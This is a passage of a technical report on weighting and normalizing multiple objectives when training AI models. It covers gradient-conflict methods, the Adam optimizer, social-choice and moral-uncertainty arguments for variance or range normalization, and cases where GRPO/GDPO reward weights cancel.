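In most of these methods, a weight on a loss has no effect, a reversed effect, or an effect that depends on the angle between gradients. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, which is designed to reduce conflict while still respecting the user's weights. RACO builds on CAGrad (*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent*) and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a separate loss for each objective.

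Each step starts from the ordinary weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. RACO then adds a correction of length c‖g₀‖, with c below 1, chosen to help whichever objective is improving least. The correction is itself a weighted mix of the objectives' gradients. With declared weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the unmodified method often put most of the correction on the second objective. RACO therefore caps each correction weight at the declared weight, so correction weights of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.1 and 0.2.

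RACO restores the correction to its full length after applying the cap, which weakens the cap's effect. In this example, the second objective still has twice the correction weight of the first. If the correction weights were 0 and 1 before the cap, it would change nothing, because capping them would shorten the correction without changing its direction.

The length limit is a stronger safeguard because it keeps the correction shorter than g₀, so the two can't cancel. The update is therefore zero only where the weighted gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, any point where training settles is a critical point of the declared weighted loss. In the one-parameter model with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, RACO would settle at 0.4, as the weighted sum does. The weights still apply to losses in their original units.

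The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts well and briefly. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved quality, but only RACO also made the model favor shorter summaries. On a safety dataset, they compared RACO with the fixed weighted sum and one other method on four models, using GPT-5.1 as a judge instructed to put harmlessness first. RACO won 47% to 71% of the comparisons with equal weights, and 53% to 77% with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. They chose c separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, while the weighted sum has no such setting.

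### What Adam does to a weight

Developers usually pass the combined gradient to an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales it again. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. Multiplying all the losses by 10 multiplies both m and √v by 10, so the step stays the same.

Elich and colleagues worked out how this affects the weights of separate tasks. Their networks have a shared part and a separate head for each task, which is a few final layers that produce only that task's output. Only that task's loss affects the head's parameters, so a constant weight on the task multiplies m and √v by the same number there and cancels in their ratio.

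On shared parameters, Adam normalizes the sum of the tasks' gradients. Suppose two tasks always produce gradients of 3 and −1 for one shared parameter. With both weights at 1, the sum is 2, and Adam moves the parameter by a full step in one direction. If the second task's weight is raised to 4, the sum is −1, and Adam moves the parameter just as far in the other direction. Weights of 10 and 40 would have the same effect as 1 and 4, because only the ratio matters.

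Under plain gradient descent, a task's weight acts as a learning rate for that task throughout the network. Under Adam, the weight mostly cancels in the task's own head, so it mainly affects the shared part of the network. It still affects the heads indirectly, because changes in the shared part change the heads' inputs. Weights that vary during training also don't cancel fully, because Adam's running averages still contain gradients scaled by earlier weights. A language model trained on several rewards usually has no separate heads, so the ratios between its rewards affect every parameter.

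Adam can also cancel the effect of a combination rule. Suppose the gradient with norm 10 is nonzero for only one parameter, and the gradient with norm 1 is nonzero only for another. The plain sum, Nash-MTL and MGDA then give Adam very different combined gradients. But if the gradients stay constant, Adam moves both parameters equally far under all three rules. MGDA's combined gradient would improve both objectives equally if applied directly, but not after Adam rescales it.

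The choice of optimizer also affects comparisons between methods. On street images with a small network, Elich and colleagues found that uncertainty weighting scored best on average with Adam, and CAGrad scored best with gradient descent and momentum. Across two datasets and two networks, no specialized method trained with gradient descent beat equal weights with Adam on every measure. Using a separate Adam optimizer for each task did better still in almost all cases. It makes updates to the whole network independent of the scale of each loss, so it also cancels any constant weight the developer puts on a loss.

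### Specialized methods against fixed weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) asked in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* whether such methods achieve anything that well-chosen fixed weights can't. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the weights by changing the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. This produced a curve of trade-offs between the two tasks. The results from MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm and two other methods all fell on this curve. In most runs, the weights that these methods computed hardly changed during training, so they were effectively fixed.

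The ranking of the methods depended on each language's weight in the final score. MGDA came first when French had 90% of the weight, but GradNorm and PCGrad beat it when the languages had equal weight. For every weighting, some fixed sampling rate did at least as well as every method.

A second experiment replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. A mix of about 30% Romanian and 70% French gave the best test results on both languages. The specialized methods gave the two languages nearly equal weight and did significantly worse on new text. Computing separate gradients also cut training speed by more than half, and Xin and colleagues got better results on both languages by using that time to train a model with four times as many layers.

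They suspect that many reported gains came from poorly tuned baselines. When they simulated searches over only three learning rates, which three they chose caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed. A researcher who repeats each run with several seeds could therefore still mistake a lucky learning rate for a better method.

Kurin and colleagues added up the losses with equal, untuned weights and used standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. No specialized method consistently beat this on image tasks or in reinforcement learning. They suggest that the specialized methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less compute can also do. Their benchmarks scored average performance across tasks, so equal weights roughly matched how the benchmarks were scored. A developer with unequal priorities would still have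 to find suitable weights, which usually takes several training runs. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that fixed weights often match or beat specialized methods, treats the compute needed to find them as the main open problem, and proposes a way to find them in a single run.

The 2026 experiments with language models are more mixed. In the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment of Fang and colleagues, CAGrad scored 5.183 and 6.626, and Aligned-MTL, another gradient method, scored 5.065 and 6.501, both worse than the plain sum. PCGrad scored 5.212 and 6.710, slightly better than the plain sum, but the researchers recorded no conflicts in either version, so PCGrad never changed a gradient and the difference can only be noise. ORPG and RACO beat fixed weights, but neither study rules out that a full search over weights would have closed the gap. RACO's comparison is better evidence because it used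 five pairs of weights and ORPG's used one, though RACO also had its extra setting to tune.

### Compromises that no fixed weights reach

*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out a theoretical limit of fixed weights. They can't reach some points on the Pareto front, such as (4, 4) in the earlier example. If every loss were a convex function of the parameters, some set of weights would lead to each point on the front, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex.

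*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studied how much this matters in linear networks with one shared layer and a separate head for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit all tasks as well as any linear model could, and any positive weights achieve this. With fewer units, the tasks compete for them, and the achievable outcomes form several curved surfaces. Balanced compromises can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet.

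Training on a weighted sum of objectives can miss a balanced solution, as a small case shows. Suppose three tasks share a single unit, and the ideal predictions for any two tasks have a correlation of −0.2. The network can capture 36% of each task's ideal predictions, and no other solution improves on this for one task without being worse for another. It can also capture 80% of any one task and 20% of each of the other two. Averaged over these three lopsided solutions, each task gets 40%. Whatever the weights, at least one lopsided solution therefore has a higher weighted total than the balanced solution, so training on the sum will never prefer the balanced one. Hu and colleagues propose a remedy based on randomization. In this case, choosing one of the three lopsided networks at random for each input would give every task 40% on average, compared with 36% from the balanced network. This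 suits a developer who cares about averages, but not one who needs every answer to be acceptable on all three tasks.

In an experiment on real data, Hu and colleagues found that specialized methods reached balanced solutions that fixed weights missed. Xin and colleagues saw no such gap in translation, so this limit of fixed weights doesn't appear in every problem. In the linear model, a wider network removes the limit because each task has its own output. A chatbot's objectives all apply to the same answer, so extra units can't make that answer both brief and exhaustive.

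## What it means to weight objectives equally

A developer with no view on which of two objectives matters more will usually want them to count equally. The methods in the previous sections equalize different quantities, which imply different exchange rates between the objectives. Suppose a model's helpfulness scores range from 0 to 10, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Its safety score is 0 or 1, and 90% of its answers are safe, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The loss is the average shortfall from a perfect score, which is 4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. The helpfulness gradient has a norm of 2, and the safety gradient is perpendicular to it and has a norm of 1.

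| Equal quantity | Method | Helpfulness points per safety point |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Separate normalization | 6.7 |
| Range | Rescaling from 0 to 1 | 10 |
| Gradient length | Unit gradients | 2 |
| Value of a 1% cut in the loss | Uncertainty weighting | 40 |
| Loss decrease per step | MGDA | 4 |

In the report's first example, one answer was four points more helpful than the other but unsafe. The unsafe answer wins under equal gradient lengths, the two answers tie under equal loss decreases, and the safe answer wins under the other three rules. Variance and range describe the answers, while the last three quantities also depend on how far training has progressed.

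### Why utilities have no common unit

Economists face the same problem when they add up the preferences of different people. In the standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, a person's utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose Alice likes coffee best, then tea, then water. She is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water. Her utility for tea therefore lies 70% of the way from water to coffee. Utilities of 0 for water, 0.7 for tea and 1 for coffee describe her preferences, but so do 0, 70 and 100, or 20, 27 and 30. Her choices determine the proportions between the gaps, but not the zero point or the size of the unit. Alice's and Bob's preferences therefore cannot show that the gap between coffee and tea is twice as large for her as the gap between beer and vodka is for him.

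In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support weighted sums. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) states it in a modern form: if every person and society as a whole choose consistently between gambles, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society maximizes a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) points out that it allows society to give almost no weight to someone with "bad taste", or extra weight to someone whose preferences are unusual.

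Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, list four ways in which economists have tried to supply a common unit:

- Treat the smallest difference that each person can notice as equally valuable.
- Use people's answers to surveys about their happiness.
- Imagine an observer who might turn out to be anyone and has to compare the lives on offer.
- Give a good option a utility of 1 and a bad option a utility of 0 for everyone.

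The last is the same as range normalization if the good and bad options are each person's best and worst. The log odds behind reward models provide a common unit, but it measures agreement among annotators rather than importance.

### The equal-say case for variance

The strongest argument for equal variance comes from work on moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is right can rate each option under every theory and weight the ratings by the theories' probabilities. But moral theories have no common unit either. Under average utilitarianism, a population's value is its average well-being, and under total utilitarianism it is the sum. If the two scales match for worlds with one inhabitant, the stakes in a world of billions are vastly larger under total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism then determines almost every decision about population, even if it is much less likely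 to be right. If the scales match for worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision instead.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose a principle of equal say, under which equally probable theories should have equal influence. To measure influence when there are two options, they treat a theory's ratings of them as the coordinates of a point on a plane. Theories that rate both options the same lie on the diagonal and have no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from the diagonal can measure its say. A theory that rates the options −4 and 1 is five times as far from the diagonal as one that rates them 3 and 4. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings, so theories have equal say when their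 ratings have equal variance.

The result depends on how one measures distance. Straight-line distance leads to normalizing by variance, but if only the largest difference on any single option counts, the same argument leads to normalizing by range. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, and add an argument from voting power. Suppose a theory becomes slightly more probable, and nobody knows yet how probable the others are. Variance normalization is the only rule under which this improves the expected decision by the same amount for every theory, measured on that theory's own normalized scale.

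Their case against range normalization is an example. Sophie gives a 1% probability to a theory that forbids all lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Lying is at the bottom of the first theory's scale, so range normalization makes it as bad as the worst outcome on the utilitarian scale. Sophie therefore has to tell the truth. Range normalization favors any theory that sorts options into two classes, because ordinary decisions then span that theory's whole range.

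A yes-or-no safety reward sorts answers in the same way, and in the opening table, equalizing ranges gives it more weight than equalizing variances does. But when fewer than about 4% of answers are unsafe, the standard deviation of safety drops below 0.2, and equalizing variances gives safety more weight than equalizing ranges does.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also consider the objection that one can be unfair to people but not to theories. They disagree about whether giving theories equal say reveals how the theories really compare, but they think it can help people decide when no true comparison exists. The objection seems stronger for training objectives. Fairness doesn't require giving a formatting reward as much influence as a safety reward, and a developer who knows that safety matters more has no reason to stay neutral between them. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post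 by someone who worked on the problem with them, reports that their search for a principled normalization produced no clear winner.

### The axioms behind range normalization

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) argues for range normalization starting from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking. The rule should prefer whatever everyone prefers, and no single person should dictate the result. It should also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning the social ranking of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two. With three or more alternatives, no rule meets all these conditions.

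Dhillon and Mertens mainly weaken the independence condition, so that the social ranking can respond to how strongly people hold their preferences. The only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms rescales each person's utilities so that their worst alternative gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them up across people.

Börgers and Choo reach the same rule from similar axioms with a simpler proof. Suppose a planner raises the probability of Bob's best outcome by one percentage point and lowers that of his worst by the same amount. The axioms determine how large a shift in the opposite direction for Alice would leave the planner indifferent. Under separability, the required shift depends only on Alice's and Bob's preferences. Under invariance, if everyone considers an alternative equivalent to some gamble over the remaining ones, the required shift stays the same when people change their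 minds about which gamble. Under anonymity, it doesn't matter who holds which preferences. Together, the axioms imply that the required shift is one percentage point.

The equal weights in this argument come mainly from the anonymity axiom. In an earlier derivation, *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1995) says that if any single axiom makes people comparable, it must be anonymity, because it rules out different scales for different people. Börgers and Choo later found errors in the published version of that derivation, so theirs is the safer guide to the theorem. Few people would object to anonymity among citizens. Among objectives, however, it requires that swapping the helpfulness and safety preferences leave the overall ranking unchanged, which a developer who cares more about safety would reject. The theorem therefore can't establish whether equal weights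 are appropriate for that developer.

### An answer nobody would choose

The main objection to range normalization is that the result depends on which options are present. Suppose a model writes three answers to a prompt, and a developer rescales each reward to a range of 0 to 1 and adds them. Then the model writes a fourth answer, which is useless and very unsafe.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with three answers | Total with four answers |
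|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | −9 | – | 0 |

Answer 2 wins at first, but adding answer 4 makes answer 1 the winner. Answer 4 is inferior to answer 3, which is just as helpful and much safer. But adding it widens the range of safety scores from 1 point to 10, so a safety point that was worth ten helpfulness points is now worth one. Arrow objected in 1951 that inferior options could affect the result in this way and called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory".

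Variance normalization has this problem too. In the same example, the value of a safety point falls from 8.7 helpfulness points to 1.04, and the winner changes. Variance also depends on how often each answer is repeated. Without answer 4, if the model had written answer 2 nine times instead of once, a safety point would be worth 5.6 helpfulness points instead of 8.7, while the ranges would stay the same.

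Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that any statistical rule that normalizes separately within each decision can also produce cycles. When there are only two answers, rescaling gives one point to the better answer on each objective, so the result is a majority vote. Suppose three answers rank P, Q, R on helpfulness, Q, R, P on safety, and R, P, Q on brevity. P then beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two objectives to one. Training on pairs of answers normalized in this way would push the model from Q to P, from P to R, and from R back to Q.

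### What the defenders reply

One reply is that a sensible decision needs information that the other options provide. Dhillon and Mertens begin with a passage from Arrow's book in which he concedes that comparisons with further alternatives are the only possible evidence that one person's preference is stronger than another's.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) illustrates this with a choice between two plans for five children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each, but the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five children prefer the first plan, but their ranking of the two plans doesn't show that they care much less about the outcome than the fifth child does. This becomes clear only when the ranking also includes outcomes in which one of the four dies instead, because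 losing a toy is trivial compared with dying.

Another reply is to fix in advance the set of options used for normalization. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) explains that Dhillon and Mertens assume this set already includes each person's best and worst conceivable alternatives, so no new option can stretch the range. Peitler and Schlag show that normalizing over the available options and normalizing over all possible options both have an axiomatic basis. The first preserves Arrow's independence condition but lets the menu affect the ranking, while the second does the reverse.

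Fixing the set makes the ranking consistent, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. If the developer had set the bottom of the safety scale at −9 from the beginning, answer 1 would have won both times. At −99, a safety point would be worth only a tenth of a helpfulness point. The worse the disaster the developer imagines, the less ordinary differences in safety count, although a developer who worries about disasters presumably wants safety to count for more.

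Gonczarowski and Segev propose measuring each range only over the Pareto front, so that answer 4 has no effect. In the example, only answers 1 and 2 are on the front, and they tie. But this method removes the influence of dominated options only. If the fourth answer scored 11 for helpfulness and −9 for safety, it would be on the front because it is the most helpful. A safety point would then be worth half a helpfulness point, and the presence of an answer even less safe than answer 1 would make answer 1 beat answer 2.

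Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to normalize once over all the decisions that someone might face, so that the stakes can vary between decisions. A lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant, and normalizing within each decision would erase that difference. In training, rewards can similarly be normalized with statistics from one group of answers or with frozen statistics, which Xu and colleagues used for their medical chatbot. Group statistics scale the small safety differences between answers about baking bread to the same size as the large ones between answers about drug doses. Frozen statistics preserve the difference in size, but they require measuring a representative set of answers beforehand.

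Range normalization likewise requires the developer to know the range in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) avoids this by scoring each answer against the others in its batch. On two pairs of objectives, the resulting Pareto fronts, averaged over five runs, were close to those from range normalization. Similar compromises are therefore available under both methods, but equal weights may select a different one under each.

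### Why a weight needs a range

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, account for a changing range by distinguishing two kinds of weight. An importance weight expresses how much an attribute matters in general, while a swing weight expresses how much it matters to go from the worst to the best value on a particular scale. If an attribute's range becomes ten times as wide, its swing weight should also grow tenfold before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

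To set swing weights, a developer can imagine an answer that scores worst on everything and ask which single improvement would be most valuable. If raising safety from 0 to 1 is as valuable as raising helpfulness from 0 to 10, the weights are equal. When answer 4 extends the safety scale down to −9, the weight on safety has to rise from 1 to 10. Answer 2 then scores 10.6 and answer 1 scores 10.0, so answer 2 keeps its lead of 0.6. The objection about irrelevant options no longer applies, because the weights now depend on the developer's judgment about value instead of on the scale alone.

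*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows what can happen when weights aren't adjusted for the range of each objective. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. When prices are rescaled from 0 to 10, the $200 difference spans the whole scale. The cheapest car wins with a score of 7.0, compared with 3.0 for the most expensive, which is best on everything else. If the buyer adjusts the weights fully for the narrow price range, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

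When an attribute's range changes, people don't adjust its weight enough. Researchers measure this with an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust their weights fully. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjusted less than the theory requires with both methods tested. Monat's review gives an average index of 0.34 for these experiments. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people for weights. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people stated importance weights directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they stated how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

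Even an index of 0.62 can be too low, because with the weights Monat lists for that index in the car example, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9. A developer who assigns 0.5 to helpfulness and 0.5 to safety without looking at their ranges is using the direct method, which did worst in Fischer's experiments.

Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. People may have a fixed trade-off in mind, such as a price for an hour of their time, and that shouldn't change because the options are more alike or less alike. Their mistake would be applying the same weights to a rescaled attribute. Monat's review describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron that support this reading. Ranges made no difference in five of them but made a substantial difference in the sixth, where the researchers had invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants couldn't relate to anything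 they knew. A reward model's scores are similarly unfamiliar. A developer who has no idea what 0.7 means may treat the range of scores they see as a guide to value, even if it reflects only the answers a model happened to write.

Monat proposes setting the ends of each scale from the decision-maker's experience, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for televisions that cost between $5,050 and $5,200. Like Dhillon and Mertens's fixed set, this keeps the scale from changing when an option is added or removed, but the weights still apply only to the ends someone chose.

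### When the objectives are people's preferences

Sometimes each training objective represents the preferences of a person or group. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), for example, treats RLHF for a varied population as maximizing the sum of users' utilities. Equal weighting has a moral basis in such cases that it lacks for objectives like formatting and safety, because people can have an equal claim to consideration.

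Adding up users' utilities without adjustment doesn't weight the users equally if the utilities are fitted to their choices. Users who choose more consistently get larger gaps between the fitted utilities of their options, so they count for more in the sum. A consistent user may have stronger preferences, or she may just answer more carefully.

Range normalization treats the gap between best and worst outcomes as equally important for everyone. Karni and Weymark describe this as a normative judgment, because it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. It limits the influence of someone with extreme preferences but amplifies mild ones. For example, a user who barely cares which answer appears gets as much weight as one whose health depends on it.

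Fleurbaey and Zuber object that range normalization gives no consistent priority to people who are badly off. They would instead make a small gain equally valuable for everyone at the poverty line. If people are risk-averse, a small gain for anyone below the line then counts more than the same gain for anyone above it. This defines the common unit at a point society has chosen for a reason, which may not be true of the best and worst available options.

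Equal ranges also give people a reason to misreport. Suppose a user's true utilities for three answers are 1, 0.8 and 0, and she expects a close contest between the first two. By reporting 0 for the second, she increases her influence on that contest from 0.2 to 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no normalization is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

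To combine the preferences of several groups, *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses a family of averages that ranges from the ordinary weighted sum to the lowest reward among the objectives. It lets groups differ in their weights but assumes that every reward already lies between 0 and the same upper limit, which leaves the choice of a common unit to an earlier step. Between the sum and the lowest reward is the product of rewards, which, as in Nash-MTL, needs no common unit but does need a meaningful zero. For example, answers with rewards of (1, 4) and (2, 2.5) have products of 4 and 5, so the second wins. Adding 10 to the first reward of each answer changes the products to 44 and 30, so the first wins.

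### Values without an exchange rate

All these rules produce an exchange rate between objectives, but some philosophers deny that every pair of values has one. They call two values incommensurable if no common scale can measure both. Options involving such values may still be comparable. For example, someone can judge that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better than explaining it, without having a rate for converting safety into helpfulness.

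A well-known argument for incommensurability uses hard choices. Suppose a doctor compares a blunt explanation of a diagnosis with a gentle, less complete one, and judges neither to be better. If they were exactly equal in value, making the gentle one slightly clearer would make it better. Often the doctor still judges neither to be better, which suggests that the two were never equal on a single scale. But the doctor may only be uncertain about how much completeness to give up for gentleness, and a small improvement wouldn't resolve that uncertainty either.

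Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest, more speculatively than in the rest of their article, that normalization could help even with incommensurable values. A government might have to decide whether to adopt a development program that would improve well-being but damage the environment. Normalizing the two values would let it decide while giving each equal consideration. The resulting exchange rate between them would be a convention for reaching a decision, and the government could choose a different rate without being wrong about any fact concerning the values.

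Developers can do something similar by training one reward model on overall judgments. Annotators choose the better answer for a stated purpose, without scoring helpfulness and safety separately. The trade-off between the two can then vary from case to case, as it probably should between a question about a bread recipe and one about a drug dose. But the reward model reduces each judgment to one number, so the trade-offs are harder to inspect than a pair of weights.

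A developer who rejects exchange rates could train only on pairs in which one answer is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This would exclude the conflicts that make weights necessary. But if the objectives conflicted as often as helpfulness and concision did in Tsoi and Dönmez's experiments, most of the data would go unused, and the model's behavior when objectives conflict would depend on how it generalized from the pairs that remained.

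## Stating priorities so that training follows them

Suppose a developer decides that safety matters three times as much as style. Developers usually put such a decision into training by declaring a weight, but the weight's effect depends on where in the calculation they apply it.

### A weight that cancels

Multiplying a reward by a positive weight w also multiplies its mean and its standard deviation by w. If standardization comes afterwards, the weight cancels:

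(w·rⱼ − w·mean(r)) / (w·std(r)) = (rⱼ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Under separate normalization, a weight applied to the raw reward cancels out, so a weight of 100 gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.01. To have an effect, the weight must multiply the standardized reward, which is where Liu and colleagues apply it in GDPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example for the TRL library, with a weight of 1.0 for correctness and 0.5 for format. If the developer instead makes the format check return 0.5 for a pass, the advantages don't change. Under sum-then-normalize, the same change halves the weight of format.

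Standardization cancels any order-preserving transformation of a yes-or-no reward, not just a weight. The reward has only two values, so such a transformation can only shift and rescale them, and standardization removes both changes. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that scales rewards differently for each prompt. Group standardization cancels this scaling when the rewards are yes-or-no, so the method applies its multiplier after standardization. Nonlinear transformations of continuous rewards still have an effect after standardization, though standardization changes that effect.

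A developer can also leave one reward out of the standardization. *PersonalPlan* (2026), on planning personalized programming lessons, standardizes three quality scores but not the penalty for invalid output, so the penalty keeps its size relative to them. But GRPO then standardizes the total, which includes subtracting the group's mean, so the penalty still disappears if every answer in the group receives the same one.

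### Rubric weights with no effect

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, ran into this cancellation at Apple while training models on medical questions. Each question has a rubric of 5 to 17 weighted criteria, with weights such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. They multiplied these yes-or-no scores by the weights and then standardized each criterion within its group of 16 answers, which cancelled the weights and so removed the intended distinction between essential and optional criteria.

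They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the weights applied after standardization. On HealthBench, a test that grades answers to 5,000 health questions, GDPO's final score rose from 0.026 to 0.213 with this change. Its best score during training rose only from 0.198 to 0.213, so the main difference was that the weighted run did not collapse. Five other runs without effective weights ended at 0.022 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.026, so the 0.026 is unlikely to be bad luck, although the 0.213 comes from a single run.

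The main experiments used five runs per method. The table gives the best score during training, followed by the final score.

| Model size | Plain weighted sum | GDPO | RVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.180, 0.154 |
| 7B | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.214, 0.152 |
| 14B | 0.232, 0.039 | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.254, 0.217 |

At 7B and 14B, the best scores of the plain weighted sum were higher than GDPO's. One possible reason is that the sum preserved the rubric weights. Separate normalization also had little to offer here, because every criterion already had the same scale of 0 to 1 before weighting. GDPO had a higher final score at 3B, and the final scores at the larger sizes were similarly poor. (The researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its HealthBench score, which flatters all the methods.)

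### Halving a weight without changing behavior

A weight in the right place can still have little effect. In the math experiments with GDPO, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on staying under 4,000 tokens. They also tested a conditioned length reward, which an answer earns only if it is both short enough and correct. These are GDPO's results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems:

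| Length weight | Ordinary reward: accuracy | Ordinary reward: over the limit | Conditioned reward: accuracy | Conditioned reward: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the problems and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers. With the ordinary reward, halving the length weight barely changed how often answers were too long, and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 made overlong answers less common, the opposite of the intended effect. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then 96% of answers stayed within the limit. GRPO showed the same pattern, with 2.1% of answers over the limit at a weight of 1, 2.3% at 0.5 and 4.9% at 0.25.

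Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems, so the model learns to do it at almost any weight. Normalization probably contributes too. Under GRPO, the length weight cancels in every group where all the answers are right or all are wrong, because length is then the only reward that varies. Under GDPO, the standardized gap between short and overlong answers in a group of 16 grows from 2.0 when half are overlong to 4.1 when only one is, enough to offset a halved weight.

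### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

With both weights at 1, the ordinary sum gives one point each to a correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer that is short. The conditioned reward removes this tie by giving the wrong answer zero points. If every answer to a problem is wrong, training no longer reinforces the shortest one.

At a length weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME by 4.6 percentage points, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Averaged over five math benchmarks, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 4.9%. With GRPO, average accuracy stayed at 68.3% while overlong answers rose from 0.9% to 10.7%, so letting more answers exceed the limit didn't automatically make the model more accurate.

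Conditioning also increases the weight of correctness once nearly all answers are short. The conditioned length reward is then almost identical to the correctness reward, so the total reward counts correctness twice.

Liu and colleagues conclude that weights have more predictable effects with the conditioned reward. The GRPO results fit this conclusion, since lowering the length weight in steps from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of overlong AIME answers from 29.2% to 38.3%, then 43.8%, then 51.2%. The GDPO results fit it less well, because almost all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and cutting the weight further to 0.25 added less than one percentage point.

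The same idea works for safety. In the report's first example, answer A scored 8 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and answer B scored 4 and 1. If only safe answers can earn the helpfulness reward, the totals are 0 and 5, and B scores higher however the developer rescales helpfulness. This requires helpfulness scores that can't be negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, an unsafe answer would get 0 for helpfulness, which is more than the −2 that a safe but poor answer might get.

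*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) protects the primary objective when combining advantages, whereas ORPG's primary-objective rule protects that objective's gradient. Under the paper's method, an answer below the group's average on the primary reward can never rank above one that is above average, however well it does on the secondary reward. With a yes-or-no primary reward, every correct answer in a mixed group ranks above every wrong one. With a continuous reward, the boundary depends on the group's average. If that average is 8.00, an answer scoring 8.01 always ranks above one scoring 7.99, even if the difference is noise. The guarantee doesn't cover two answers scoring 9.5 and 8.1, because both are above average.

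### Limiting how far strengths offset failures

Montero and colleagues designed RVPO for rubrics where a model does well on some criteria and neglects others. At 7B, GDPO's best checkpoints averaged 43.1% on HealthBench's measure of communication quality but only 12.3% on completeness. Adding or averaging standardized scores allows this imbalance because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

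RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum. If Z₁ to Z_M are an answer's standardized scores on M criteria, its advantage (before a final standardization over the batch) is

A = −(1/k) · ln((e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M)) / M)

When k is close to 0, the soft minimum is close to the ordinary average. As k increases, it approaches the lowest score. Suppose one answer scores +2 for clarity and −1 for completeness, and another scores +0.4 on both. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so GDPO ranks the lopsided answer higher. With k at 2, the soft minimum is −0.65 for the lopsided answer and 0.4 for the balanced one.

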